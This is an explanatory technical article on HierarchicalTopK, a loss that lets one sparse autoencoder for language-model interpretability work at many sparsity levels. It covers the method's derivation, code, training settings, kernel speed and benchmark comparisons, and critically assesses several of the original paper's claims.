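# HierarchicalTopK: training one sparse autoencoder for many sparsity levels

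## Why a sparse autoencoder is usually tied to one sparsity level

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs mostly to interpret language models. They normally have to fix how many directions an SAE may use at a time before training it, and an SAE trained for one number tends to do worse at others. HierarchicalTopK is a training objective meant to make a single SAE work at any number up to a chosen maximum. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues at T-Tech, a Russian technology company, introduced it in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025).

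### What an SAE computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things.

Many interpretability researchers therefore start from the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes it as the view that a model encodes many human-interpretable concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then a constant plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. The concepts far outnumber the entries in an activation vector, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and some interference is unavoidable.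 Many sets of directions and strengths would fit the same activations. An SAE narrows the choice by assuming that only a few concepts apply to any given token.

The network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of $h$ numbers into a much longer list $l$ of $D$ numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

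$$l = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,l + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the function that sets most of the list to zero. Each of the $D$ units is a latent. Latent $i$ has an activation value $l_i$, which changes from token to token, and a decoder direction $e_i$, which stays fixed after training. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Since silent latents contribute nothing, the reconstruction is a short sum:

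$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i\,:\,l_i > 0} l_i\, e_i.$$

Dictionaries are large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the 768-entry activations of GPT-2 small. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, without specifying what any latent should mean. To interpret a latent after training, a researcher collects passages on which it is active and looks for what they have in common.

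Google DeepMind (2025), which publishes SAEs for its Gemma language models, compares them to a microscope and hopes researchers will use them to audit AI agents and develop defences against jailbreaks and hallucinations. But SAEs have known flaws. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives one by one before a noun, latents that were active for the noun alone stopped being active, even though the noun still applied, as "shovel" does to a yellow shovel.

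### How an SAE keeps its code sparse

Early SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and added a penalty $\lambda\|l\|_1$ to the loss, proportional to the sum of the latent activations. The penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, because one has to tune $\lambda$ and then count how many latents are still active. It also shrinks every activation towards zero, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

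Gao and colleagues avoided both problems with the TopK function, which *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) had introduced for images. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly.

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. Gao and colleagues themselves thought this was probably not the best arrangement. In 2024, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed BatchTopK, which keeps the $nk$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens. Tokens therefore get $k$ latents only on average, and some get more than others. There may be no suitable batch when the trained SAE is in use, so Balagansky and colleagues switch to a constant threshold, chosen so that the expected number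 of active latents equals $k$.

JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start, leaving a value $z$ unchanged if $z > \theta$ and setting it to zero otherwise. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train a separate threshold for each latent and add a penalty that grows with the squared gap between the number of active latents and a target. The number of active latents varies by token, but the researcher still picks the target before training.

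Two measurements describe the result. Sparsity is the number of latents active on a token, written $L_0$:

$$L_0 = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[l_i > 0].$$

In a TopK SAE it equals $k$. Accuracy is usually reported as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-\hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

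### Few latents or many

More active latents nearly always allow a better reconstruction, but they also give a person more to read on every token. Balagansky and colleagues also worry that relaxing the limit on active latents makes latents activate together for unrelated features, which makes them harder to study in isolation.

The trade-off curve between accuracy and sparsity does not identify a best sparsity level. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the curve was smooth, with no bend where extra latents suddenly stopped improving accuracy. The paper takes this as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct, but notes that confirming this would take many more experiments.

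The choice of $k$ also changes what the latents represent, so the best value can depend on how they will be used. On images of handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey found that $k=100$ produced small local features, which were too primitive for a simple classifier to combine well but possibly useful for pre-training a deeper network. At $k=40$, the features were longer strokes, which suited the simple classifier. At $k=10$, they were too global.

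Gao and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-2 small. With a higher $k$, latents were harder to explain as short patterns of tokens, but removing a single latent disturbed fewer of the model's output predictions, which makes its effect easier to trace. Across 61 classification tasks, the best single latent's predictions first improved with $k$ and then got worse. Both benefits had reversed by $k=512$, not far below the activation's 768 entries.

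It is less clear that a high $L_0$ makes individual latents hard to understand. For Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues report that a high $L_0$ improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability scores. They used a different test, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent from examples and then uses that explanation to pick out the passages on which the latent is active. This test can capture meanings that a token pattern cannot. Neither test accounts for the extra work of examining 150 latents per token instead of 10.

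In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) recalled a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models. Joseph Bloom, who had released a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, replied that this was open to debate and that the "true L0" might be very high.

The usual solution is to train one SAE per sparsity level and let the user choose. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, does this for Gemma 3 models of five sizes. SAEs for every layer come with a target $L_0$ of 10 or 100, and four selected layers per model have targets of 10, 50 and 150. This approach requires many SAEs. For the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to) at one of those four layers, McDougall and colleagues list four dictionary sizes and three targets, which makes twelve SAEs.

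The model card for one of the 4-billion-parameter versions, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, sorts the targets into small (10–20), medium (30–60) and large (60–150). It recommends medium for most tasks, though this may vary with the use. A user who starts with an SAE trained for a small target and then wants more detail has to switch to a different network with a different dictionary, and work out again what each latent represents.

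### Changing k after training

Training one TopK SAE and changing $k$ afterwards would take less compute than training a separate SAE for each $k$. Gao and colleagues tried this in 2024. They replaced the activation function in trained SAEs with one that keeps the $k'$ largest activations, and measured reconstruction error as $k'$ varied.

They wanted to know whether the SAE had learned a progressive code. In image compression, a progressive code produces a usable picture from only part of the transmission. For an SAE, it means that the reconstruction keeps improving as one adds latents from the strongest activation to the weakest. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the term for a related property, in which the latents have a fixed order and one keeps the first $G$, regardless of which are strongest on the token.

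TopK training gave a progressive code only up to the trained $k$. The reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above it, an effect Makhzani and Frey had already noticed when they allowed a few extra units at test time and classification improved slightly. At larger values, the error became substantially worse. The language model's predictions, made with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, degraded less. Gao and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a sort of overfitting to $k$.

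The dependence on one sparsity level may come from training, which passes gradients back only through the $k$ largest activations on each token. A latent ranked just below the cutoff gets no correction on that token, even though its value before the cutoff is usually well above zero. If $k is later raised, that latent adds a sizeable vector that training never fitted to the remaining reconstruction error.

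Lowering $k$ causes a different problem. In a progressive code, each additional latent improves the reconstruction, but the first few may still reconstruct the activation poorly on their own. Suppose an activation is $(1,1)$ and the SAE trains at $k=2$. A dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has zero training loss, and so does one with the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which reconstructs the activation without needing a second latent. If only one latent is kept, the first dictionary loses half of the activation's squared length, while the second still reconstructs it exactly.

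Balagansky and colleagues write that steady improvement with each added latent is "absent in the vanilla SAE". That claim is too strong for trained TopK models, given the 2024 measurements, but it fairly describes the loss, which has no term for any level except $k$.

The remedy of Gao and colleagues, Multi-TopK, was to add such a term. Writing $\mathcal{L}(k)$ for the squared error with $k$ active latents, they trained on

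$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \frac{\mathcal{L}(4k)}{8}.$$

With $k=32$, for example, the loss adds the error at 32 latents to one eighth of the error at 128. Latents ranked 33rd to 128th on a token therefore also get corrections. These two terms were enough to produce a progressive code over all values of $k'$. In an ordinary TopK model, replacing TopK with a fixed threshold gave a higher error than TopK at any $L_0$ above the trained one. With Multi-TopK training, the threshold and TopK gave nearly the same error, so a user could switch to the threshold and let the number of latents vary by token.

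Reconstruction at $k$ itself, however, was slightly worse than with plain TopK. In an online discussion of the paper, one author said that a progressive code would let people train a single autoencoder and use it at any $k$, which would be convenient because nobody knew which $k$ was the most interpretable. But such a model did somewhat worse than one trained for the specific $k$, so the advice at the time was still to train several autoencoders.

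Multi-TopK measures the error at two sparsity levels, but earlier work had measured it at all of them. In *Rank Ordered Autoencoders*, Bertens (2016) sorted an autoencoder's hidden units by activation, rebuilt the input one unit at a time in that order, and trained on the errors of all the partial reconstructions, giving more weight to those that used more units. A running sum kept the extra computation small. Bertens wanted to avoid choosing $k$ and let the sparsity emerge from training. After training on small patches of photographs, the highest-ranked units removed the most error.

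HierarchicalTopK applies a similar idea to SAEs for language models, using a loss that averages the reconstruction error over many values of $k$. Balagansky and colleagues asked whether one model trained this way could work at every sparsity level up to a maximum $K$, without the drop in accuracy that had made training separate models the better choice in 2024.

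## How to compute the loss and train the model

A HierarchicalTopK SAE has the same encoder, decoder and dictionary as a TopK SAE. Only the training loss differs. The loss measures the reconstruction error with the strongest latent on a token, then with the strongest two, and so on up to the strongest $K$, and averages these errors.

### One training step

The encoder computes a value for each of the $D$ latents, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest, sorted from strongest to weakest. Let $l_{(i)}$ and $e_{(i)}$ be the activation value and decoder direction of the $i$-th strongest latent on the token. The reconstruction from the first $j$ latents is

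$$\hat{x}_j = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{j} l_{(i)}\, e_{(i)}.$$

Each reconstruction adds one scaled direction to the previous one, so a running sum gives all $K$ of them after a single pass through the encoder. With $\mathcal{L}(j)=\|x-\hat{x}_j\|^2$ as before, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hier}} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\mathcal{L}(j),$$

where $J$ is the set of sparsity levels to include and $|J|$ is how many there are. The full version uses $J=\{1,\dots,K\}$. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, it takes four lines:

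```python
vals, idx = torch.relu(x @ W_enc.T + b_enc).topk(K, dim=-1)  # strongest first
parts = vals.unsqueeze(-1) * W_dec[idx]                      # scaled directions
recon = b_dec + parts.cumsum(dim=1)                          # K partial sums
loss = (recon - x.unsqueeze(1)).pow(2).sum(-1).mean()
```

Here `x` is a batch of activations, one per row, and `W_dec` has one decoder direction per row. The last line averages over both the levels and the tokens in the batch.

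The running sum works only if the latents are sorted by activation. PyTorch's `topk` sorts them by default, but other ways of finding the active latents may return them in dictionary order. The tenth partial sum would then contain ten arbitrary active latents instead of the ten strongest. This mistake is easy to miss because the last partial sum is the same in any order, so the error at $K$ can look normal. The reference code of Balagansky and colleagues has no sorting step, so the caller must supply sorted latents. The speed test in T-Tech's *Flex SAE Kernels* uses random, unsorted values, which is fine for timing but would be wrong for training.

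### How the loss changes the gradients

The strongest latent is part of every partial sum, while the weakest is part of only the last. With $J=\{1,\dots,K\}$, the $i$-th strongest latent therefore enters $K-i+1$ of the $K$ terms. Writing $r_j = x-\hat{x}_j$ for the error vector left after $j$ latents, the gradient for its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{hier}}}{\partial l_{(i)}} = -\frac{2}{K}\sum_{j=i}^{K} e_{(i)}\cdot r_j.$$

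At $K=128$, the gradient for the strongest latent depends on 128 error vectors, the gradient for the 64th on 65, and the gradient for the 128th on one. In a plain TopK SAE, the gradient is $-2\,e_{(i)}\cdot r_k$, so it depends on the same final error for every active latent.

Setting the gradient to zero shows what this does to the strongest latent. If its direction has length 1, its best activation value is

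$$l_{(1)} = e_{(1)}\cdot\Big(x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=2}^{K}\frac{K-i+1}{K}\,l_{(i)}e_{(i)}\Big).$$

The TopK formula is the same without the fraction, so weaker latents can fully make up for a poor first direction. The hierarchical loss weights each latent's contribution less the lower it ranks, down to $1/128$ for the last latent at $K=128$, so the first direction has to fit more of the input by itself.

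The strongest latents are trained hardest in this sense, but the optimiser partly evens out the difference. Balagansky and colleagues use Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. The weights of a latent that always ranked near the bottom would therefore still get updates of roughly normal size. But if a latent's rank varies, the tokens on which it ranks high influence its direction more than those on which it ranks low.

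For the activation $(1,1)$ from the previous section, with $K=2$ and no bias, the TopK loss at $k=2$ is 0 whether the dictionary has the separate directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ or the merged direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The hierarchical loss is 0 with the merged direction but $(1+0)/2=0.5$ with the separate ones, because they leave a squared error of 1 after the first latent. Training with the hierarchical loss therefore favours the merged direction.

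The merged direction increases the reconstruction error on some tokens if the two concepts also occur separately. Suppose a fraction $p$ of tokens have the activation $(1,1)$, the rest are split evenly between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the dictionary has room for only two directions. With $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the average hierarchical loss is $p/2$. Replacing $(0,1)$ with the merged direction gives perfect reconstructions of $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, but leaves a squared error of 0.5 on every $(0,1)$ token, for an average of $(1-p)/4$. The dictionary with the merged direction therefore has the lower hierarchical loss when $p$ exceeds one third, even though the separate directions have the lower TopK loss for any $p$ below 1.

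A third latent would remove the conflict, since the dictionary could then hold the two separate directions and the merged one. But to minimize the hierarchical loss, the two separate latents would have to be inactive whenever both concepts apply. Whether this makes the SAE easier to interpret depends on whether the combination is a meaningful concept of its own, which the loss does not measure.

### Does every added latent improve the reconstruction?

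Balagansky and colleagues state that the best possible model under their loss improves steadily as $j$ increases, and that ordinary SAEs lack this property. They don't prove either claim.

The formula alone does not guarantee the first part, because no term compares one level with the next. For example, errors of 4, 1 and 2 have a lower average than errors of 4, 3 and 2, even though the third latent raises the error in the first sequence. A partial argument does support the claim. If the $K$-th latent increased the error on some token, setting its activation there to zero would lower $\mathcal{L}(K)$ and leave every other term unchanged. So if the encoder could choose activations freely for each token, the error would never rise at the last step. But a real SAE encoder uses the same weights for all tokens, and may be unable to set a latent to zero on one token without affecting others.

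The same argument applies to plain TopK at its own $k$, which already casts doubt on the second part of the claim. One can go further if the active directions are at right angles to one another. When a TopK SAE's activations are the best possible for a token, the final error $r_k$ has no component along any active direction. The error after $j$ latents is then

$$\mathcal{L}(j) = \mathcal{L}(k) + \sum_{i=j+1}^{k} l_{(i)}^2,$$

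which falls with every latent up to $k$. Real directions overlap, so this is only an approximation, but it suggests that steady improvement is what one should expect from an ordinary TopK SAE.

This agrees with measurements by Gao and colleagues, who found in 2024 that plain TopK gives a progressive code up to the trained $k$. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs on image embeddings at $k=32$, 64 and 128, then varied the number of latents they kept. With embeddings from the image model CLIP, the error began to rise again only above the trained $k$. HierarchicalTopK can still lower the error at the early levels, which plain TopK never trains directly.

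Another way to make one autoencoder work at several sparsity levels is to add a penalty instead of extra reconstruction terms. Jacquier and colleagues penalized the sum of a token's activations divided by the square root of their summed squares, which concentrates the activation in fewer latents. This lowered the error at values of $k$ below the trained one and kept the error almost flat at values above it. They compared the method with plain TopK, but not with HierarchicalTopK.

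Anyone who needs the loss to fall steadily as the level increases can count how often $\mathcal{L}(j)$ exceeds $\mathcal{L}(j-1)$ on held-out text. This takes little extra work because the running sum already gives $\mathcal{L}(j)$ at every level. Counting token by token is better than looking only at the average curve, which can fall smoothly even if some tokens get worse.

### Training settings

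In their main experiment, Balagansky and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents and $K=128$ on the output of the 12th layer of Gemma-2 2B, a Google language model whose activations have 2,304 entries. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0008 on one billion tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. All their experiments, including preliminary ones, took the equivalent of about 20 days on one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

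The paper lists a batch size of 8,096 tokens, which gives about 123,500 training steps. This may be a slip for 8,192, the more usual power of two. Several of the same researchers used 8,192 in a later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), of whether SAEs learn the same latents when training starts from different random weights. That study also included a HierarchicalTopK SAE and describes the training setup in more detail. At each step, the researchers drew a batch at random from a store of 262,144 activations, so that the batch did not consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents.

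Both studies normalise the decoder, which means keeping every decoder direction at length 1. Gerasimov and colleagues do this by rescaling each direction and removing the part of its gradient that points along it, so that updates rotate the direction without changing its length. Normalisation is especially important for HierarchicalTopK because sorting latents by activation puts the largest contributions first only if all directions have the same length. Otherwise, a latent with activation 1 and a direction of length 1 would rank far above one with activation 0.1 and a direction of length 10, even though both contribute equally.

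Another common problem is dead latents, which stop activating and so get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for more than 20 batches in a row. An auxiliary loss then trains the dead latents with the largest values on the current batch to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. According to Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, this loss usually uses 512 dead latents at a time and has a weight of $1/32$. Balagansky and colleagues adapted their training code from the code for that paper but do not list an auxiliary loss among their settings. Someone reproducing the method should probably include one and monitor the number of dead latents.

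The remaining choice is which levels $J$ to include in the loss. Balagansky and colleagues tried including only level 1 and every 8th, 16th, 32nd or 64th level. Using every 8th level, $J=\{1,8,16,\dots,128\}$, gave results indistinguishable from those of the full loss. It needs 17 comparisons with the input instead of 128, which they round to an eightfold saving in theory. The running sum is no shorter, because it still has to include all 128 latents.

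Using only every 64th level, $J=\{1,64,128\}$, made the reconstruction clearly worse below 128 active latents and better above 128. It got worse below 128 because the latents ranked 2nd to 64th always enter this loss together, so no term trains the reconstruction at 10 or 30 latents. The improvement above 128 may come from the greater weight on level 128, which makes up a third of this loss but only $1/128$ of the full one. Balagansky and colleagues suggest adjusting $J$ in this way when accuracy at large $k$ matters most.

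### Speed and memory

The four lines of code above are correct but use a lot of memory, because they store a separate partial reconstruction, with 2,304 entries for Gemma-2 2B, for every token and every level. Balagansky and colleagues avoid this with a custom kernel (a small GPU program) written in Triton. It computes the running sum and the error together, without saving the partial reconstructions. They compared it with compiled PyTorch code and with two existing TopK kernels, from OpenAI and the xFormers library. The table gives the time per training step (in milliseconds) and the peak memory (in GiB) for 65,536 latents.

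| Loss and implementation | Time, $K=32$ | Time, $K=64$ | Time, $K=128$ | Memory, $K=32$ | Memory, $K=64$ | Memory, $K=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, compiled PyTorch | 8.79 | 11.75 | 18.88 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| TopK, OpenAI kernel | 7.05 | 8.90 | 11.79 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| TopK, xFormers kernel | 5.58 | 6.34 | 7.96 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| HierarchicalTopK, compiled PyTorch | 12.82 | 23.38 | 43.85 | 6.29 | 10.79 | 19.80 |
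| HierarchicalTopK, Triton kernel | 6.70 | 7.99 | 10.61 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.93 |

At $K=128$, the Triton kernel is about four times as fast as the compiled PyTorch version and uses about a seventh of the memory. The PyTorch version needs roughly 0.14 GiB more for each additional level, while the kernel's memory use hardly changes. For a small $K$ or a small batch, the simpler PyTorch code may be good enough.

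Balagansky and colleagues write that the hierarchical loss "runs faster than the original TopK loss". It is faster than TopK in compiled PyTorch and than OpenAI's kernel, which takes 11% longer at $K=128$, but it is slower than the xFormers kernel, by 20% at $K=32$ and 33% at $K=128$. They made the same claim in an earlier preprint, where they used a batch of only 64 and measured 10.05 ms for their HierarchicalTopK kernel, 10.48 ms for OpenAI's kernel and 9.92 ms for their own optimised TopK kernel. The speed advantage came from better GPU code, since the hierarchical loss itself requires more arithmetic.

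A slowdown of a third is small compared with the time it takes to train several SAEs. It also affects only the SAE's training step, and collecting activations from the language model takes the same time with either loss.

### Choosing k after training

After training, the user can pick any $k$ up to $K$ and keep the $k$ largest activations on each token. Changing $k$ doesn't change the weights or the activation values of the latents that remain. For example, raising $k$ from 10 to 50 keeps the 10 strongest latents on a token and adds the next 40.

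The alternative is a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary by token. In a BatchTopK SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. They set the threshold by averaging the smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in each batch over several batches. The same procedure works for a HierarchicalTopK SAE if one applies BatchTopK with the desired $k$. Changing $k$ requires a new threshold but no further training.

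Balagansky and colleagues compared TopK with a threshold at 64 active latents. The HierarchicalTopK SAE had almost the same explained variance with TopK (0.8570) as with a threshold (0.8567), but a plain TopK SAE trained at $k=64$ fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 with a threshold. They did not report this comparison at other sparsity levels. A low threshold may also give some tokens more than $K$ active latents, which the training loss never covered. Keeping at most the $K$ strongest avoids this.

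TopK is simpler when a person has to read the latents, because the same number are active on every token. A threshold makes more sense for automated analysis of long texts, where it doesn't matter if the number varies.

### Code and licences

The kernels are available on GitHub as flexsae and on Hugging Face as T-Tech's *flex-sae*. The Hugging Face repository contains the kernels, tests and a timing example, but no trained SAEs. Users have to supply the encoder and the training loop, and could start from the public BatchTopK code. The kernels require an NVIDIA-compatible (CUDA) GPU. The hierarchical function has no setting for $J$, so users who want to train on every 8th level have to write that version of the loss themselves.

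Most of the code, including the hierarchical kernel, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The exception is the file with the TopK kernel, which T-Tech adapted from Facebook Research code under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC 4.0) that permits only non-commercial use.

The loading instructions may also need a version of Hugging Face's `kernels` library older than 0.14.0 until T-Tech moves the code to a new type of repository. According to Hugging Face's *Migrating to new kernel repo type*, a notice posted on the repository, version 0.14.0 no longer loads kernels from the current type.

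## How one model compares with separately trained ones

A single SAE for many sparsity levels is useful only if it performs nearly as well as an SAE trained for the level a researcher needs. Balagansky and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They compared one HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K=128$ against three TopK and three BatchTopK SAEs, one of each at $k=32$, 64 and 128, and against JumpReLU SAEs trained with various sparsity penalties.

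### Reconstruction on Gemma-2 2B

In the first comparison, each baseline ran at its own training sparsity, and the HierarchicalTopK SAE had an equal or lower FVU at every level. In the second, the researchers changed the number of active latents in the trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, as Gao and colleagues had done in 2024. With up to 128 active latents, the HierarchicalTopK SAE again matched or outperformed the six others.

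The BatchTopK SAEs kept improving above 128 latents, up to 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this to BatchTopK giving some tokens more than $k$ latents during training. They add that people rarely use more than 128 latents. But Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the typical range in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. Someone who expects to need 200 latents would be better off training with a larger $K$.

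Most of these results appear only as curves. Balagansky and colleagues give exact figures for explained variance at three sparsity levels:

| Active latents | HierarchicalTopK ($K=128$) | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, strongest on each token | 0.8570 | 0.8577 (trained at 64) | 0.8554 (trained at 64) |
| 64 on average, fixed threshold | 0.8567 | 0.8511 (trained at 64) | 0.8567 (trained at 64) |
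| 2 | 0.542 | 0.442 (trained at 128) | – |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.350 (trained at 128) | – |

At 64 latents, HierarchicalTopK roughly matches SAEs trained at individual sparsity levels, although Balagansky and colleagues write in the abstract that it outperforms them. It explains 0.8570 of the variance, compared with 0.8577 for TopK. BatchTopK does slightly worse in the first row, but reaches 0.8567 with the threshold it normally uses. The best figures for the three methods are within 0.001 of one another, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the differences could come from the random starting weights.

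The difference is much larger with one or two latents. The HierarchicalTopK SAE explains more variance with a single latent than the TopK SAE does with two, as expected from a loss that emphasizes the strongest latents. But this TopK SAE was trained at 128, which makes it the least suited of the three to so few latents. A researcher who wanted only a few latents per token would have picked the one trained at 32, which would probably have done better.

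The paper gives ranges of about ±0.09 for the figures at one and two latents but does not define them. The ranges are nearly the same for both models, so they may describe variation between batches of text. If so, their overlap matters little, because an easy batch raises both models' scores. The ranges also would not measure how much the result changes when the SAEs are retrained.

### A cost at the highest level

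Balagansky and colleagues repeated the experiment on layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, with TopK and BatchTopK baselines. The single SAE matched or beat the baselines at up to 64 active latents but did worse at 128. The paper shows the size of this gap only in its curves.

Multi-TopK had a similar drop in accuracy at $k$, although its extra loss term was for a larger number of latents, while the extra terms in HierarchicalTopK are for smaller numbers. In both methods, the dictionary has to work at sparsity levels that a dedicated SAE isn't trained for. With $K=128$, the error at 128 latents has a weight of only $1/128$ in the hierarchical loss, so it is not surprising that accuracy drops there first. It is less clear why there was no such gap on Gemma.

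Balagansky and colleagues reply that users can adjust this by choosing which levels to include in the loss, but they do not report trying it on Qwen. On Gemma, including only every 64th level reduced accuracy at levels below 128, so the adjustment may only move the drop in accuracy to another part of the range.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a larger drawback in their later study of random starting weights, which compared SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other training runs contained a latent with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7), and unstable if at most 5% did.

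| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

At 64 latents, HierarchicalTopK left about 15% more variance unexplained than TopK, and it did worse than a TopK SAE with only 48. This is the same weakness as in Qwen if 64 was also the maximum level in training, but if the maximum was higher, the result is harder to reconcile with the near-tie on Gemma. The study is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same company as the original paper and shares several of its authors, though they had no obvious reason to make their own method look worse.

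HierarchicalTopK improves stability substantially. TopK SAEs also become more stable at lower $k$, but the one with $k = 32$ explained less variance and had fewer stable latents than HierarchicalTopK. Only the older ReLU SAEs had a larger stable share (81.0% with 62 active latents), but they explained just 83.3% of the variance.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the extra structure in the objective makes the result depend less on the starting weights. In the earlier example of the activation $(1,1)$, plain TopK may learn either of two equally good dictionaries, depending on the starting weights, whereas the hierarchical loss is lower for one of them.

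In the same study's TopK SAEs, stable latents represented phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings more often than unstable ones did. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones.

### Automated interpretability scores

Balagansky and colleagues used the detection score from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) to check whether the latents remain understandable at higher $k$. They ran the SAEBench version, which by default samples 1,000 latents that are not dead. GPT-4o mini generates a short explanation of each latent from passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked. A judge model then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 unmarked, shuffled passages activate the latent. Two of these passages have the highest activations,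 two come from a sample that favours high activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Most latents are inactive on most random passages, so a judge that always answered "not active" would get about 10 of the 14 right, or 0.71. Scores therefore have less room to differ than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

The HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 tended to score lower than those trained at 32. That decline fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding that a lower $L_0$ often helps interpretability. Balagansky and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical loss avoids the usual trade-off.

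Part of this result follows from the setup. The TopK scores at 32 and 128 come from two different networks, but the HierarchicalTopK scores come from one network with the same latents and activation values. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 only adds tokens on which a latent ranks between 33rd and 128th. The passages with its highest activations, which shape the explanation and supply two of the test passages, will often be the same at both settings. A plain TopK SAE trained at 128 and cut to 32 might also have kept its scores nearly constant. Comparing the methods at 128 latents avoids this problem, but the paper shows those scores only as histograms, without averages.

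The missing averages matter because the test is noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on a published SAE of about the same size, for the same layer of Gemma-2 2B, and got a mean score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Training adds more variation. When Chanin compared four variants of another SAE design, with three training runs each, the differences between variants on this test were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

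It is also somewhat unclear what a high score means. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built baselines that constrained either the latents' directions or their activation patterns to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights can score about as well as SAEs trained on a real one. However, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report in an update to their blog post on the benchmark that SAEs for a trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for a random one on nearly all their tests. Even so, if the partly random baselines come within 0.03 of fully trained SAEs, two SAEs with similar scores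 could still differ a good deal in how meaningful their latents are.

Balagansky and colleagues offer a possible reason for the good scores. Hierarchical training produced more latents with high activation values and shifted the distribution of activation frequencies towards rarer latents. But the frequencies of all latents must add up to the average number active per token. If two SAEs both use 128 latents per token and one has more rare latents, some of its others must be active more often. The test samples latents regardless of how often they are active, so a few very common ones barely affect the score, even though someone reading the active latents token by token would see them constantly.

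### Almost-dead latents and overlapping directions

Balagansky and colleagues also asked why ordinary SAEs do badly when a user lowers $k$. They counted "almost dead" latents, which are active on fewer than one token in 100,000. For SAEs trained at $k = 128$, the counts were similar across methods at that $k$. When they lowered $k$ to 64 and 32, the counts rose more in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs than in the HierarchicalTopK SAE.

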